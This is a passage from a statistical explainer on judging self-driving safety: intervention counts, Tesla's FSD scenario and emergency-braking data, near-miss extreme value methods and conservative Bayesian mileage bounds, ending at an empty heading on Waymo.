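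White may be right about their supervision, but FSD could still make them safer if they would otherwise drive unaided. The invented network fails every 1,000 miles, and 1 in 10 of its uncorrected failures ends in a crash. If we ignore crashes that other people cause, a driver who has 0.51 major collisions per million miles when driving manually, the average for Teslas with active safety features, is safer with FSD only if they miss fewer than about 1 failure in 200. Someone who crashes three times as often can miss up to 1 in 65 and still benefit. Tesla's collision tables do not separate drivers by age, so they can't show whether FSD would make a typical 93-year-old safer.

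## What intervention counts can show

An intervention, or disengagement, is when a human takes over from the driving system. Takeovers happen far more often than crashes, so a test of a few thousand miles can produce enough of them to count. They also reveal errors that drivers corrected before a crash could happen.

The usual statistic is miles per intervention, which is total miles divided by total interventions. If one driver takes over once in 1,000 miles and another ten times in 1,000 miles, together they have 11 interventions in 2,000 miles, or one per 182 miles. Averaging their separate figures of 1,000 and 100 gives a misleading 550.

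A few difficult miles can largely determine the average distance between interventions. Suppose a system needs a takeover every 40 miles in cities and every 1,000 miles on highways. A driver who splits their miles equally between the two will take over every 77 miles on average, while one who drives 90 percent of their miles on highways will take over every 294. In January 2025, Fortune reported that one volunteer tracker's figure for miles between critical interventions dropped to 40 when its owner counted only city driving.

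The count also depends on who is supervising and what instructions they have. When the car approaches a junction a little fast, a nervous driver brakes, while a confident one waits another second and may find that the car stops by itself. Tesla trains its engineering drivers in Europe to use FSD (Supervised) "with as little human input as possible", which should produce fewer takeovers than telling them to step in at the first doubt.

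### Why drivers take over

On the FSD Community Tracker, a website where owners log their drives, a disengagement counts as critical if it involves a safety issue, such as avoiding an accident or running a red light. The site uses "intervention" only for smaller inputs that leave the system on, such as a tap on the accelerator.

| Reason for taking over | Example | Tracker's category | Likely result if nobody acted |
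|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | The car holds up the driver behind | Non-critical | Delay |
| Navigation | It is in the wrong lane for an exit | Non-critical | A longer trip |
| Law | It rolls through a stop sign on an empty street | Critical | A violation, but no crash |
| Imminent danger | It turns across an oncoming car | Critical | Probably a crash |

The boundaries are blurred, since a car in the wrong lane may cut across traffic at the last moment to reach its exit.

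The intervention rate for version 12.5 of FSD depends heavily on what counts as an intervention. AMCI Testing (2024), an independent firm, drove it for more than 1,000 miles on city streets, rural highways, mountain roads and freeways. Its drivers intervened more than 75 times, or once every 13 miles. Electrek reported that volunteers had driven more than 14,000 miles on 12.5.1 releases, and that the same drives had a disengagement every 31 miles and a critical one every 174. Chance can't explain the gap between 13 and 31 miles, because the 95 percent interval for AMCI's figure is only about 11 to 17 miles.

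### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report takeovers every year. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement occurred when the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. Companies had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety, so a company that interpreted the rule broadly could look worse than a rival whose cars drove equally well.

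The California DMV's notice *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The DMV cautions that the testing reports are not meant for comparing companies. The reports also left out systems below Level 3, such as FSD (Supervised), and commercial services operating under deployment permits.

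California adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, that drop disengagement reports. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must instead report:

- total miles driven
- driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane and need a human to move them
- hard braking during tests, defined as a loss of at least 3 m/s of speed at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more
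- test drivers' takeovers in response to a system failure

Some of the new provisions took effect immediately and others will follow in stages, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

A sensor can measure hard braking without anyone's judgement. But the new category of system failure is narrower than the old disengagement, because it covers only malfunctions that prevent the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis". If a neural network misjudges one gap in traffic and then drives on normally, a company might reasonably conclude that nothing malfunctioned, even though the driver had to prevent a crash.

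### Volunteer trackers

Volunteers on the FSD tracker use the car's screen to log problems as they drive, and the site recognises its top contributors each week. According to Fortune (2025), the site's data in July 2025 showed a critical disengagement about every 340 miles on city and highway roads combined. In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth extracted records for 387 testers and reported about 395 miles per critical disengagement for version 13.2.9 and 1,950 for version 14 as of June 2026.

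These volunteers are mostly experienced enthusiasts, so their results may not apply to ordinary owners. Small samples also make the figures swing widely. Version 14.1 at one point showed 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, and the figure then fell sharply when Tesla released version 14.2 to far more drivers. Roth attributes the peak to a handful of early drives. That is plausible, because if the figure came from a single critical disengagement in 9,300 miles, the 95 percent interval would run from about 1,700 to 370,000 miles per disengagement.

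Roth also argues that the software can't have become much worse, because the share of drives with no critical disengagement barely changed. This is weak evidence, since that share would barely change even if critical disengagements became several times more frequent. If each drive is 10 miles long, a fall from 9,300 to 1,950 miles per critical disengagement lowers the share only from 99.9 to 99.5 percent.

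### Independent road tests and company counts

A testing firm can use the same trained drivers and the same rules throughout, but it can't drive very far. The short distance mattered less in 2024, when AMCI's drivers intervened every 13 miles. If version 14 needs a critical takeover every 1,950 miles, a 1,000-mile test has a 60 percent chance of including none. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent requires 96 takeovers, or about 187,000 miles of driving.

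AMCI's 2026 evaluation covered just over 1,000 miles in fair weather. Cannon reports that the evaluators found much better vehicle control but frequent errors in navigation and lane position, some of which required takeovers to avoid hazards. A test this short can identify kinds of error but can't establish how rare the most dangerous ones are. Guy Mangiamele, who directs AMCI's testing, told Government Technology in 2024 that the most critical errors were "split-second events" that even professional drivers had to concentrate to catch.

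Tesla could provide far better numbers, since its cars already count the miles since the last intervention. But Elon Musk has refused to share the company's data on disengagements, according to Fortune. Tesla's European evidence dashboard mentions "disengagement rate improvements" and refers readers to its fourth study, which is about driver fatigue and contains no disengagement rates.

### A 99 percent pass rate and a failure every 10 kilometres

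The dashboard includes one detailed set of takeover data, from Tesla's 611 fixed-route drives. Trained drivers made these trips between June and November 2025 in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. The trips total about 22,900 km, calculated by multiplying the length of each route by its number of trips.

Tesla marked features along each route, such as traffic lights and crosswalks, and counted each pass through one as a scenario test. The system failed a test if the driver judged a takeover necessary for safety or to prevent a traffic violation.

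| Scenario | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 73,230 | 572 | 0.8% |
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 0.3% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 2.5% |
| Bus stop | 18,749 | 8 | 0.04% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 7.1% |
| Avoiding a bus lane | 1,329 | 95 | 7.1% |
| All 24 types | 233,021 | 2,267 | 1.0% |

Tesla advertises an overall pass rate above 99 percent, which is correct. But the routes contained about 10.2 tests per kilometre, so the failure rate by distance is

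10.2 × 0.0097 = 0.099 failures per km

or about one every 10 km. An average trip was 37 km long, took 72 minutes and included 381 tests, of which FSD failed 3.7. If failures were independent, only about 2 percent of trips would have had none.

The pass rate depends on how many tests Tesla defines. If Tesla had marked twice as many features and FSD had handled all the extra ones correctly, the pass rate would have risen to 99.5 percent with the same number of takeovers. A similar problem affects a comparison in AMCI Testing's *Far from perfect results underscore a growing need for regulatory standards*, which suggests aiming for the standard set for automatic aircraft landing in the 1970s, less than one failure in 150,000 occurrences. FSD failed one scenario test in 103, but driving through a crosswalk is not equivalent to landing an aircraft, and many of the failed tests would not have ended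 in a crash.

Tesla deliberately chose difficult routes and says they do not represent normal driving, so one failure every 10 km is not an estimate of how often an ordinary European driver would have to take over. One takeover can also fail several tests, for example at a junction with a traffic light and a crosswalk. If no takeover failed more than one traffic-light test, there were at least 846 takeovers, so they were 10 to 27 km apart on average. But Tesla did not count takeovers outside the marked scenarios, so the true distance could be shorter.

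Some failures were also concentrated in a few places. Tesla divides its daytime results into six groups, apparently one for each city. FSD failed 26 of 113 highway exits in one group and none of the 507 in the other five. The pass rate for highway exits therefore depends heavily on how many trips Tesla made on each route.

Tesla also reports "zero safety-critical events". That can't mean that no driver had to take over for safety, because such takeovers are one of the two grounds for failing a test. The result shows that FSD and a trained driver together avoided serious trouble on 611 trips, but not what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

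### Replaying a takeover without the driver

Counterfactual replay estimates what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Engineers use the car's recording of the seconds before the takeover to rebuild the scene in a simulator, then let the driving software continue without the driver's input. They can repeat the simulation with small changes in speed or reaction time to see how much these affect the outcome.

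Suppose a fleet has 200 critical takeovers in 400,000 miles, and 10 of them end in a collision when replayed in a simulator without the driver's intervention. The estimated collision rate without a driver is then one per 40,000 miles, though sampling error alone leaves a range of about one per 22,000 to one per 83,000 miles. If the simulator also missed collisions in 10 of the other 190 takeovers, the estimate should be twice as high.

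Small errors can change whether a replay ends in a collision. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs 16 metres to stop. If the software in the replay starts braking 17 metres from a stopped van, the car stops in time. If it starts at 15 metres, about 0.14 seconds later, the car hits the van at 13 km/h.

Other road users are harder to simulate, because the recording shows how they responded to a car whose driver intervened. If the simulator repeats a cyclist's recorded movements, the cyclist may ride into a car that they would have avoided in reality. If it assumes the cyclist always notices the car and swerves, it may miss collisions that would have happened.

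Replaying a takeover in simulation is harder with an end-to-end system, because the simulator has to generate new camera images once the simulated car leaves its recorded path and views the street from new positions. If low sun caused the original error and the generated images lack its glare, the network may drive correctly in the replay. Replays of takeovers also cover only the errors that drivers corrected, so engineers have to add any crashes or near misses that followed uncorrected errors.

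### Better software or more trusting drivers

A falling intervention rate could mean that the network makes fewer mistakes or that drivers tolerate more of them. Using the earlier symbols for the rate of hazardous failures, h, and the share that drivers miss, m,

takeovers per mile = h(1 − m) + u

where u is the rate of takeovers that turn out to be unnecessary. The figures below are invented.

| | Hazardous failures per 1,000 miles | Share missed | Unnecessary takeovers per 1,000 miles | Miles per takeover | Missed failures per million miles |
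|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 in 500 | 3 | 250 | 2 |
| Better software | 0.5 | 1 in 500 | 1.5 | 500 | 1 |
| More trusting drivers | 1 | 1 in 50 | 1 | 500 | 20 |

Better software and more trusting drivers both double the distance between takeovers, but better software halves the number of missed failures, while greater trust multiplies it by ten. The extra misses barely change the intervention count, because drivers in the last row still catch 98 percent of failures. Nearly all of the apparent improvement in that row comes from drivers no longer stepping in when they are merely unsure.

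Real drivers seem to become more trusting. An Electrek writer who had urged caution for over a decade described becoming complacent after travelling hundreds of miles at a time without intervening. Since May 2026, Tesla has shown some owners how many miles their car has driven since the last human intervention, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*. This gives owners with a long streak a small reason to delay taking over.

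A company could separate the two explanations by having the same drivers test the old and new versions on the same routes, under the same instructions, without telling them which version they had. It could also replay takeovers in simulation to see what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. If the software has improved, simulated collisions per mile should fall. If drivers have only become more trusting, that rate should stay about the same, but a larger share of the remaining takeovers will end in a collision when replayed.

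Critical disengagements on the volunteer tracker became about five times rarer between versions 13 and 14, while Tesla's miles per major collision rose by only about 8 percent as version 14 spread through the fleet. Less attentive drivers, crashes caused by other road users, miles driven on older versions and the shift towards city streets may each explain part of the difference. Publishing simulated collisions per mile for each version would help show which explanation matters most.

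## Estimating rare crashes from near misses

A car's sensors can measure how close it came to hitting something, so they can record a near miss whether or not the driver takes over. Near misses are also far more common than crashes. In North America in 2025, manually driven Teslas had about 370 automatic emergency-braking activations for every major collision. Analysts use such frequent events, called surrogate measures, to estimate the risk of rare crashes.

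Time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. A car that is 30 metres behind another and travelling 10 m/s faster has a time to collision of 3 seconds. Post-encroachment time is useful when paths cross. If a cyclist clears a spot in a junction and a car reaches it 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Analysts also count hard braking, which Tesla defines as slowing by at least 3 m/s², and emergency-braking activations, in which the car brakes by itself because it detects an imminent collision.

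Encounters with the same time to collision can differ greatly in danger. If the car ahead keeps a steady speed, the braking needed to avoid it is the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision. With 1.5 seconds left, a car closing at 5 m/s has to brake at 1.7 m/s², while one closing at 20 m/s has to brake at 6.7 m/s². The brake threat number is the required braking divided by the car's maximum braking. For a maximum of 8 m/s², the two encounters have brake threat numbers of 0.21 and 0.83. If the number is above 1, braking alone can't prevent the crash.

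### The link between near misses and crashes

If every crash follows a near miss, then

crashes per mile = near misses per mile × chance that a near miss ends in a crash

A system with half as many near misses as human drivers is twice as safe only if its near misses are as likely as theirs to end in a crash. If they are twice as likely, the system crashes as often as human drivers do.

Much of the evidence for surrogates comes from comparing roads. In *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), Google researchers compared hard braking recorded through Android Auto with police-reported crashes on individual stretches of road in California and Virginia. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study of eight junctions with traffic lights, where rear-end crashes over 4.5 years correlated strongly with hard braking more than 400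 feet before the stop line.

Such results can help a highway agency find dangerous junctions. But because nearly all the data came from human drivers, the results don't show that software which rarely brakes hard is safer than a person. People often brake hard because they noticed a hazard late, while a network that never detects the hazard won't brake for it at all.

A change in driving style alone can also reduce hard braking. In a European field test with more than 900 vehicles, adaptive cruise control and collision warnings cut harsh braking by 67 percent, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Adaptive cruise control and forward collision warning systems can reduce harsh braking* (2014). Keeping a steady distance from the car ahead prevents many rear-end conflicts but does little to prevent a collision with a driver who runs a red light on a cross street.

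The mix of crash types matters for the same reason. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix in federal reports on automated vehicles with that in a national sample of police-reported crashes. If automated vehicles have relatively few frontal crashes and many side impacts, a surrogate based on forward braking will relate differently to their total crash rate.

### Extreme value theory

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that counting near misses doesn't show how likely a crash is. Extreme value theory estimates that probability by extrapolating from the closest encounters. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) explains the method using coastal defences. Engineers may have only ten years of sea-level data but need a barrier that will last a hundred, so they fit a curve to the highest recorded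 levels and extend it.

For driving, analysts often negate the time to collision, so that larger values are more dangerous and a crash happens at zero. The theory has two forms.

The block maxima method divides the driving into equal blocks, such as hours, and keeps only the most dangerous value from each. If the blocks are long enough, these values approximately follow the generalised extreme value distribution:

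G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ sets the location of the curve, σ its spread and ξ the shape of its tail. The probability of a crash in one block is 1 − G(0). If that is 1 in 10,000 for one-hour blocks, the car should crash about once every 10,000 hours. The approximation is poor when blocks are short, but lengthening them leaves fewer values to fit. The method also throws away useful data when several near misses happen in the same block.

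The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every encounter more dangerous than some threshold u. Beyond a high enough threshold, the excess y approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This approach uses more of the data, but *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) warns that the result is highly sensitive to the choice of threshold. Analysts also have to group readings from the same encounter, because a sensor may record one near miss dozens of times.

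### A worked example

Suppose that in a million miles a car has 400 encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. The threshold is then −1.5, and a crash requires an excess of 1.5 seconds. If the scale σ is 0.30 seconds and the shape ξ is −0.10, the chance that one of these encounters ends in a crash is

(1 − 0.10 × 1.5/0.30)^(1/0.10) = 0.5^10 = 1/1,024

and the expected number of crashes is 400/1,024, or 0.39 per million miles. The table repeats the calculation for other shapes. At a shape of zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

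| Shape ξ | Chance that an encounter ends in a crash | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 148 | 2.7 | 370,000 |
| −0.10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.39 | 2.6 million |
| −0.15 | 1 in 10,300 | 0.039 | 26 million |
| −0.20 | None | 0 | No crash predicted |

Changing the shape parameter from −0.10 to −0.15 cuts the predicted crash rate by a factor of ten. At −0.20 the predicted rate is zero, even though the car could still crash. This happens because a negative shape parameter gives the curve an end point, σ/|ξ| beyond the threshold. Here that is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 seconds, exactly where a crash would begin.

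Four hundred encounters are too few to distinguish these shapes. The standard error of the shape is about 0.04, so an estimate of −0.15 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.23 to −0.07. When uncertainty in both shape and scale is included, the interval for the estimate of 0.39 crashes per million miles runs from about 0.06 to 2.7.

Counting crashes directly would be about as precise after one crash, which would take 2.6 million miles on average. In this example, near misses therefore reduce the driving needed by a factor of about 2.6, even though they are a thousand times more common than crashes. The reduction grows as crashes become rarer, but the estimate then depends more on the unobserved part of the curve.

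The interval also assumes that the curve is correct. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that extreme value theory requires a process smooth enough to extend to unobserved levels. A neural network may not meet this requirement. Suppose its ordinary near misses come from braking slightly late, but once every 2 million miles it fails to detect a stopped lorry and, with nobody supervising, drives into it. That adds 0.5 crashes per million miles. The 400 ordinary encounters would look the same with or without this flaw, so a curve fitted to them can't predict these crashes.

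### How well the method has predicted crashes

In 2006 Songchitruksa and Tarko applied extreme value theory to right-angle crashes at urban junctions. Songchitruksa's dissertation, *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, describes the method. Cameras filmed selected junctions for eight hours each, and people measured the post-encroachment times from the video because automatic image processing was too inaccurate. The estimated crash rates showed a promising relationship with past crash counts, but with large margins of error. A simulation suggested that a few weeks of observation would give estimates as precise as three years of crash counts. This would save considerable time at a junction, where the same movements repeat all day, but a car meets a much wider variety of situations.

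*Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) used a field test of 250,000 km, or about 155,000 miles. By the rule of three, a crash-free record over that distance would show only that the crash rate was below 19 per million miles. Extreme value theory gave reasonable estimates compared with national statistics for rear-end crashes.

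That is encouraging, but the validation covered human drivers and one type of crash. Two ways of fitting the curve also gave different answers. When the researchers used only the few most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average. They attributed this to the drivers being trained testers, which is plausible, but the drivers would also have appeared safer if the method had underestimated the risk. Åsljung listed automated vehicles as a next step, since the method might not work as well for them.

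Åsljung and Fredriksson, in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that the choice of surrogate also significantly affected the results. Measures of how close a car is to the point where it can no longer avoid a collision worked better than time to collision. Later studies of automated driving have therefore often used one such measure, the brake threat number.

Morando (2025), in *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, applied block maxima to cars following one another on a test track. The estimated risk of a rear-end crash with adaptive cruise control was extremely low, but higher than for the human drivers. Morando attributes this to the humans driving more cautiously than people usually do in real traffic. Comparisons based on surrogate measures need a fair baseline, as do those based on crash rates.

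Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, used field data from Volvo cars to estimate the average time between failures, with confidence intervals. They chose the threshold by optimising several criteria at once. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but only a comparison with real crashes can test whether the fitted tail extends to crashes.

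Other recent work estimates how dangerous roads are. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used sensor data from Waymo's cars and treated each pair of vehicles in conflict as a block. Its six sites supplied between 45 and 108 values each, so the model pooled information across them. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to near misses in simulated traffic. A developer could do the same with a simulated driving system, but the simulated road users would have to behave realistically in the rare, close encounters for which real data are scarcest.

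### Tesla's emergency braking and its crashes

Tesla's evidence dashboard compares rates of surrogate events, such as emergency braking, and treats lower rates as evidence of safety, without extrapolating from near misses to crashes. It also gives collision rates for the same months and, for emergency braking in North America, the same miles, so readers can check how well the surrogate predicts crashes. The ratios below compare FSD (Supervised) with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features.

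| Road type | Emergency-braking ratio | Major-collision ratio | Activations per major collision, manual | Activations per major collision, FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.27 | 0.55 | 557 | 263 |
| Arterial | 0.20 | 0.31 | 383 | 239 |
| Urban collector | 0.19 | 0.50 | 304 | 115 |
| Local access | 0.16 | 0.60 | 344 | 94 |

Both measures favour FSD on every type of road, but the surrogate overstates the benefit on all of them. If major collisions had fallen as much as emergency braking, FSD would have had about 160 major collisions in 2025 instead of 382.

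Emergency braking data suggest that FSD brings the largest benefit on local access roads, where collision data show the smallest. The collision ratios for highways, urban collectors and local roads have overlapping intervals, so their order could be due to chance. But chance can't explain the gap on local roads between the braking ratio of 0.16 and the collision ratio of 0.60, which has an interval of 0.45 to 0.79.

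The last two columns of the table show why the prediction fails. Relative to the number of activations, FSD had between 1.6 and 3.7 times as many major collisions as manual driving. This doesn't necessarily mean that its near misses were more dangerous. Emergency braking responds mainly to obstacles in the car's path, while Tesla's collision count also includes crashes in which another driver hits the Tesla from behind or from the side. Suppose 48 percent of manual drivers' major collisions on local roads were the kind that emergency braking responds to. If FSD cut those by 84 percent and left the rest unchanged, its collision ratio would be

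0.48 × 0.16 + 0.52 = 0.60

which matches the real figure. Tesla could test this explanation by publishing frontal collisions separately.

Interventions by the supervising driver may also lower the number of near misses recorded for FSD. A driver who sees the car approaching a stopped van too fast will often brake before the emergency system does, so the records show a takeover but no activation. If the driver takes over a second before an activation, Tesla may attribute the activation to manual driving, because the dashboard states its five-second rule only for collisions.

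FSD and the emergency-braking system depend on the same car's sensors, so glare that hides a pedestrian from one could hide them from the other. The car would then hit the pedestrian without activating emergency braking. A low activation count could therefore reflect missed detections rather than safe driving.

Tesla defends the measure by citing research in which cars with emergency braking had about 50 percent fewer police-reported rear-end crashes. That is good evidence that emergency braking prevents crashes, but it doesn't show that a car with 84 percent fewer activations will have 84 percent fewer crashes. Many activations probably happen when an attentive driver brakes late on purpose or is about to change lanes. Software that keeps a longer following distance would eliminate those harmless cases first, so a larger share of the remaining ones would be serious.

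### Smooth driving and safe driving

Tesla's results for North America vary widely across its other surrogates. The acceleration and horn data cover June 2 to September 9, 2025, and the rest cover January to October. None of the figures for other roads is adjusted for the mix of road types.

| Event | FSD's ratio on highways | FSD's ratio on other roads |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up by 3 m/s² or more | 0.06 | 0.17 |
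| Emergency braking | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Use of the horn | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Slowing by 3 m/s² or more | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Cornering at 3 m/s² or more | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Minor collision | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Major collision | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A company that reported only rapid acceleration could suggest that FSD was 18 times safer on highways, even though major collisions fell by less than half. Among human drivers, rapid acceleration may predict crashes because impatient drivers also follow too closely and take risks at junctions. But engineers can train a network to accelerate gently without improving its judgement of gaps in traffic. Horn use is an even weaker guide, because only the driver can sound the horn, and a driver who is supervising may have less reason to do so.

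The ratio for cornering is closest to the collision ratios, but one match doesn't show that cornering is a reliable surrogate. Tesla cites research, again comparing roads, that found more crashes on bends with more cornering above this limit.

Tesla also could not correct for the exaggeration with a fixed factor, because the surrogate understated FSD's apparent advantage in the company's study of highway lane changes. The emergency-braking ratio there was 0.18, while the minor-collision ratio was 0.01. Manual drivers had one minor collision for every 10 emergency-braking activations, and FSD had one for every 173. Selection may explain much of FSD's apparent advantage, but if the surrogate's link to crashes were stable, selection should have lowered the emergency-braking ratio just as much.

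### European local roads

Tesla has too few collisions in its European engineering tests to compare crash rates, so surrogates such as emergency-braking activations matter more there. On local access roads, the engineering fleet had 37 activations in 54,000 miles, or 683 per million miles. European customers driving manually had 654 per million. FSD therefore did no better than manual driving on these roads, although in North America it had 84 percent fewer activations.

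Tesla stresses that 37 activations is a small number and gives an interval of 481 to 941 per million miles. The true uncertainty is greater because the activations came in clusters. The variance of the daily counts was 6.3 times their mean, which widens the interval to roughly 305 to 1,530. FSD's activation rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.47 times the manual driving rate to more than twice that rate, but even 0.47 is far above the North American ratio of 0.16.

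Narrower streets could be part of the reason, and Tesla notes that the data mix several software versions. Tesla also says that these figures show the system's "true performance" because its engineering drivers rarely intervene. If so, FSD's North American record may look better than the software would achieve on its own, because customers take over early. Early takeovers can't be the whole explanation, because on European highways the engineering fleet had 92 percent fewer activations than manual drivers, a larger reduction than in North America, though that figure is based on only four activations.

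Tesla's summary reports that activations were 77 to 97 percent lower on all the other European road types, but its table shows a 70 percent reduction on urban collectors. More importantly, over half of the engineering fleet's 69 activations happened on local roads, which made up 6 percent of its miles, so an average over all roads would hide where the system performed worst.

Tesla has enough data to test whether near misses can predict FSD's crashes. It could fit a curve to the brake threat numbers from 10 million miles of driving, publish a predicted rate of frontal collisions for each road type, and compare it with the actual rate over the next billion miles. Because drivers may take over just before a near miss, the data would have to include the five seconds after each takeover. A few successful predictions, on different roads and with different software versions, would be much stronger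 evidence than another surrogate with a low ratio.

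## Combining road miles with earlier evidence

Recording near misses provides more information per mile. A developer can also reduce the driving it needs by using evidence from before road testing. Its engineers may have reviewed the design, run the software through millions of simulated miles and staged dangerous situations on a closed course. The zero-event bound of 275 million miles does not account for this evidence, so a thoroughly tested system and a hastily built prototype would need the same number of death-free miles.

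Bayesian inference includes earlier evidence through a prior distribution, which states how probable each possible death rate was before the road test. Bayes' theorem multiplies each of these probabilities by the chance of getting the test results at that rate. For a rate of x deaths per mile and n miles without a death, that chance is e^(−xn). High rates therefore lose most of their probability. The assessor's posterior confidence that the system meets a target rate is the share of the resulting distribution below that target.

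### How a convenient curve adds optimism

Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a system's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. To apply Bayes' theorem, the assessor needs a whole prior distribution, and so picks a standard formula that fits this one belief. An exponential curve with 90 percent of its area below a tenth of the human rate has only one part in 10 billion of its area above the human rate. The choice of curve therefore makes the assessor appear almost certain that the car is safer than human drivers before it has driven a mile.

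Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that such choices do little harm when there are plenty of data. But with few or no crashes, the shape of the curve can largely determine the answer.

### Assuming the least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then finds the lowest posterior confidence given by any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) presented an early version, and later versions covered conventional systems such as nuclear protection software. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to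 self-driving cars and to tests in which failures occur.

For a test without deaths, let t be the prior confidence that the death rate is at most e. The target rate p is higher than e, and the fleet drives n miles. The least favourable prior follows from looking at three ranges of possible rates:

- **At or below e.** This range has total probability t. A clean record is least likely at the top of the range, so the worst case puts all of t at exactly e.
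- **Between e and p.** These rates also meet the target, so any probability here would raise the final confidence. The worst case puts none here.
- **Above p.** This range gets the remaining 1 − t. A clean record is most likely just above p, so the worst case puts everything there.

The posterior confidence is then

t·exp(−en) / [t·exp(−en) + (1 − t)·exp(−pn)]

Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving for the number of miles gives

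n = ln[19(1 − t)/t] / (p − e)

where 19 is the ratio of 0.95 to 0.05. Let p be the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and e a tenth of that. With t = 0.9, the fleet needs 0.747 / (9.81 × 10⁻⁹) = 76 million miles. The last column below repeats the calculation for major collisions, using the rate of 0.51 per million miles for manually driven Teslas.

| Prior confidence t | Miles without a death | Miles without a major collision |
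|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | None | None |
| 0.9 | 76 million | 1.6 million |
| 0.8 | 159 million | 3.4 million |
| 0.5 | 300 million | 6.4 million |
| 0.1 | 524 million | 11.2 million |
| Zero-event bound (no prior) | 275 million | 5.9 million |

Weak prior confidence requires more test miles than having no prior at all. When prior confidence t is 0.9, the odds that the system meets the target start at 9 to 1, and the road test has to slightly more than double them to reach 19 to 1. When t is 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9, so the test has to multiply them by 171. In the worst case, doubling the odds takes about 71 million death-free miles, because a car slightly worse than human drivers would often have a clean record over that distance too. The zero-event bound does not depend on how plausible such a car was beforehand. The two methods require the same mileage when t is about 0.56.

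Zhao and colleagues set e at a hundredth of the human rate, which requires 69 million miles for t = 0.9 and 476 million for t = 0.1. Making e ten times stricter reduces the required miles by less than a tenth, but makes 90 percent confidence in it much harder to justify. The developer also cannot claim a rate below e, however many failure-free miles the system drives.

The same formula shows that Tesla's European engineering miles should change an assessor's confidence only a little. Suppose an assessor initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the fleet's collision rate was at most half the customers' manual-driving rate of 1.17 collisions per million miles. After 993,940 miles without a collision, the assessor could be at least 64 percent confident that the fleet's rate was no higher than the customers' manual-driving rate.

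The least favourable prior depends on the question, so assessors can't reuse the same one for every question. After 10 million death-free miles with t = 0.9, the prior in the derivation gives an expected death rate of 0.20 per 100 million miles. A different prior, which places the doubtful 10 percent at a much higher death rate, also fits the assessor's beliefs and gives 0.50, the worst case for the expected rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the wrong worst case always errs towards optimism.

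### After a death

If k people died during the test, the chance of that result is proportional to xᵏ·exp(−xn). Extremely low rates then fit the evidence badly, because a nearly perfect car would be unlikely to have killed anyone. The least favourable prior therefore moves the probability t from e down to the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

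With t = 0.9 and one death, the fleet in the worked example needs 1.56 billion miles instead of 76 million, while the ordinary upper limit would require 435 million. Most of the increase comes from the floor, which is so low that all the driving in the United States would produce about one death in 300 years. Raising the floor to one death per 10¹² miles cuts the requirement to 920 million miles, and raising it to one per 10¹⁰ cuts it to 500 million, so an assessor has to justify the floor as carefully as t. The floor should be higher still if the count includes deaths that other drivers cause, because a drunk driver can hit a perfectly driven car.

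The conservative method is most useful when there are no crashes or very few, and it becomes less useful as deaths accumulate. In one example from the 2020 study, a fleet has 43 deaths and the target is 20 percent below the human rate. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally probable, requires 6.4 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 78.9 billion. After that many miles, the fleet's observed death rate would be a sixteenth of the target. Zhao and colleagues defend the extra miles as in the interest of public safety, but with 43 deaths an ordinary confidence interval is already informative.

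### What the researchers found in Waymo's data

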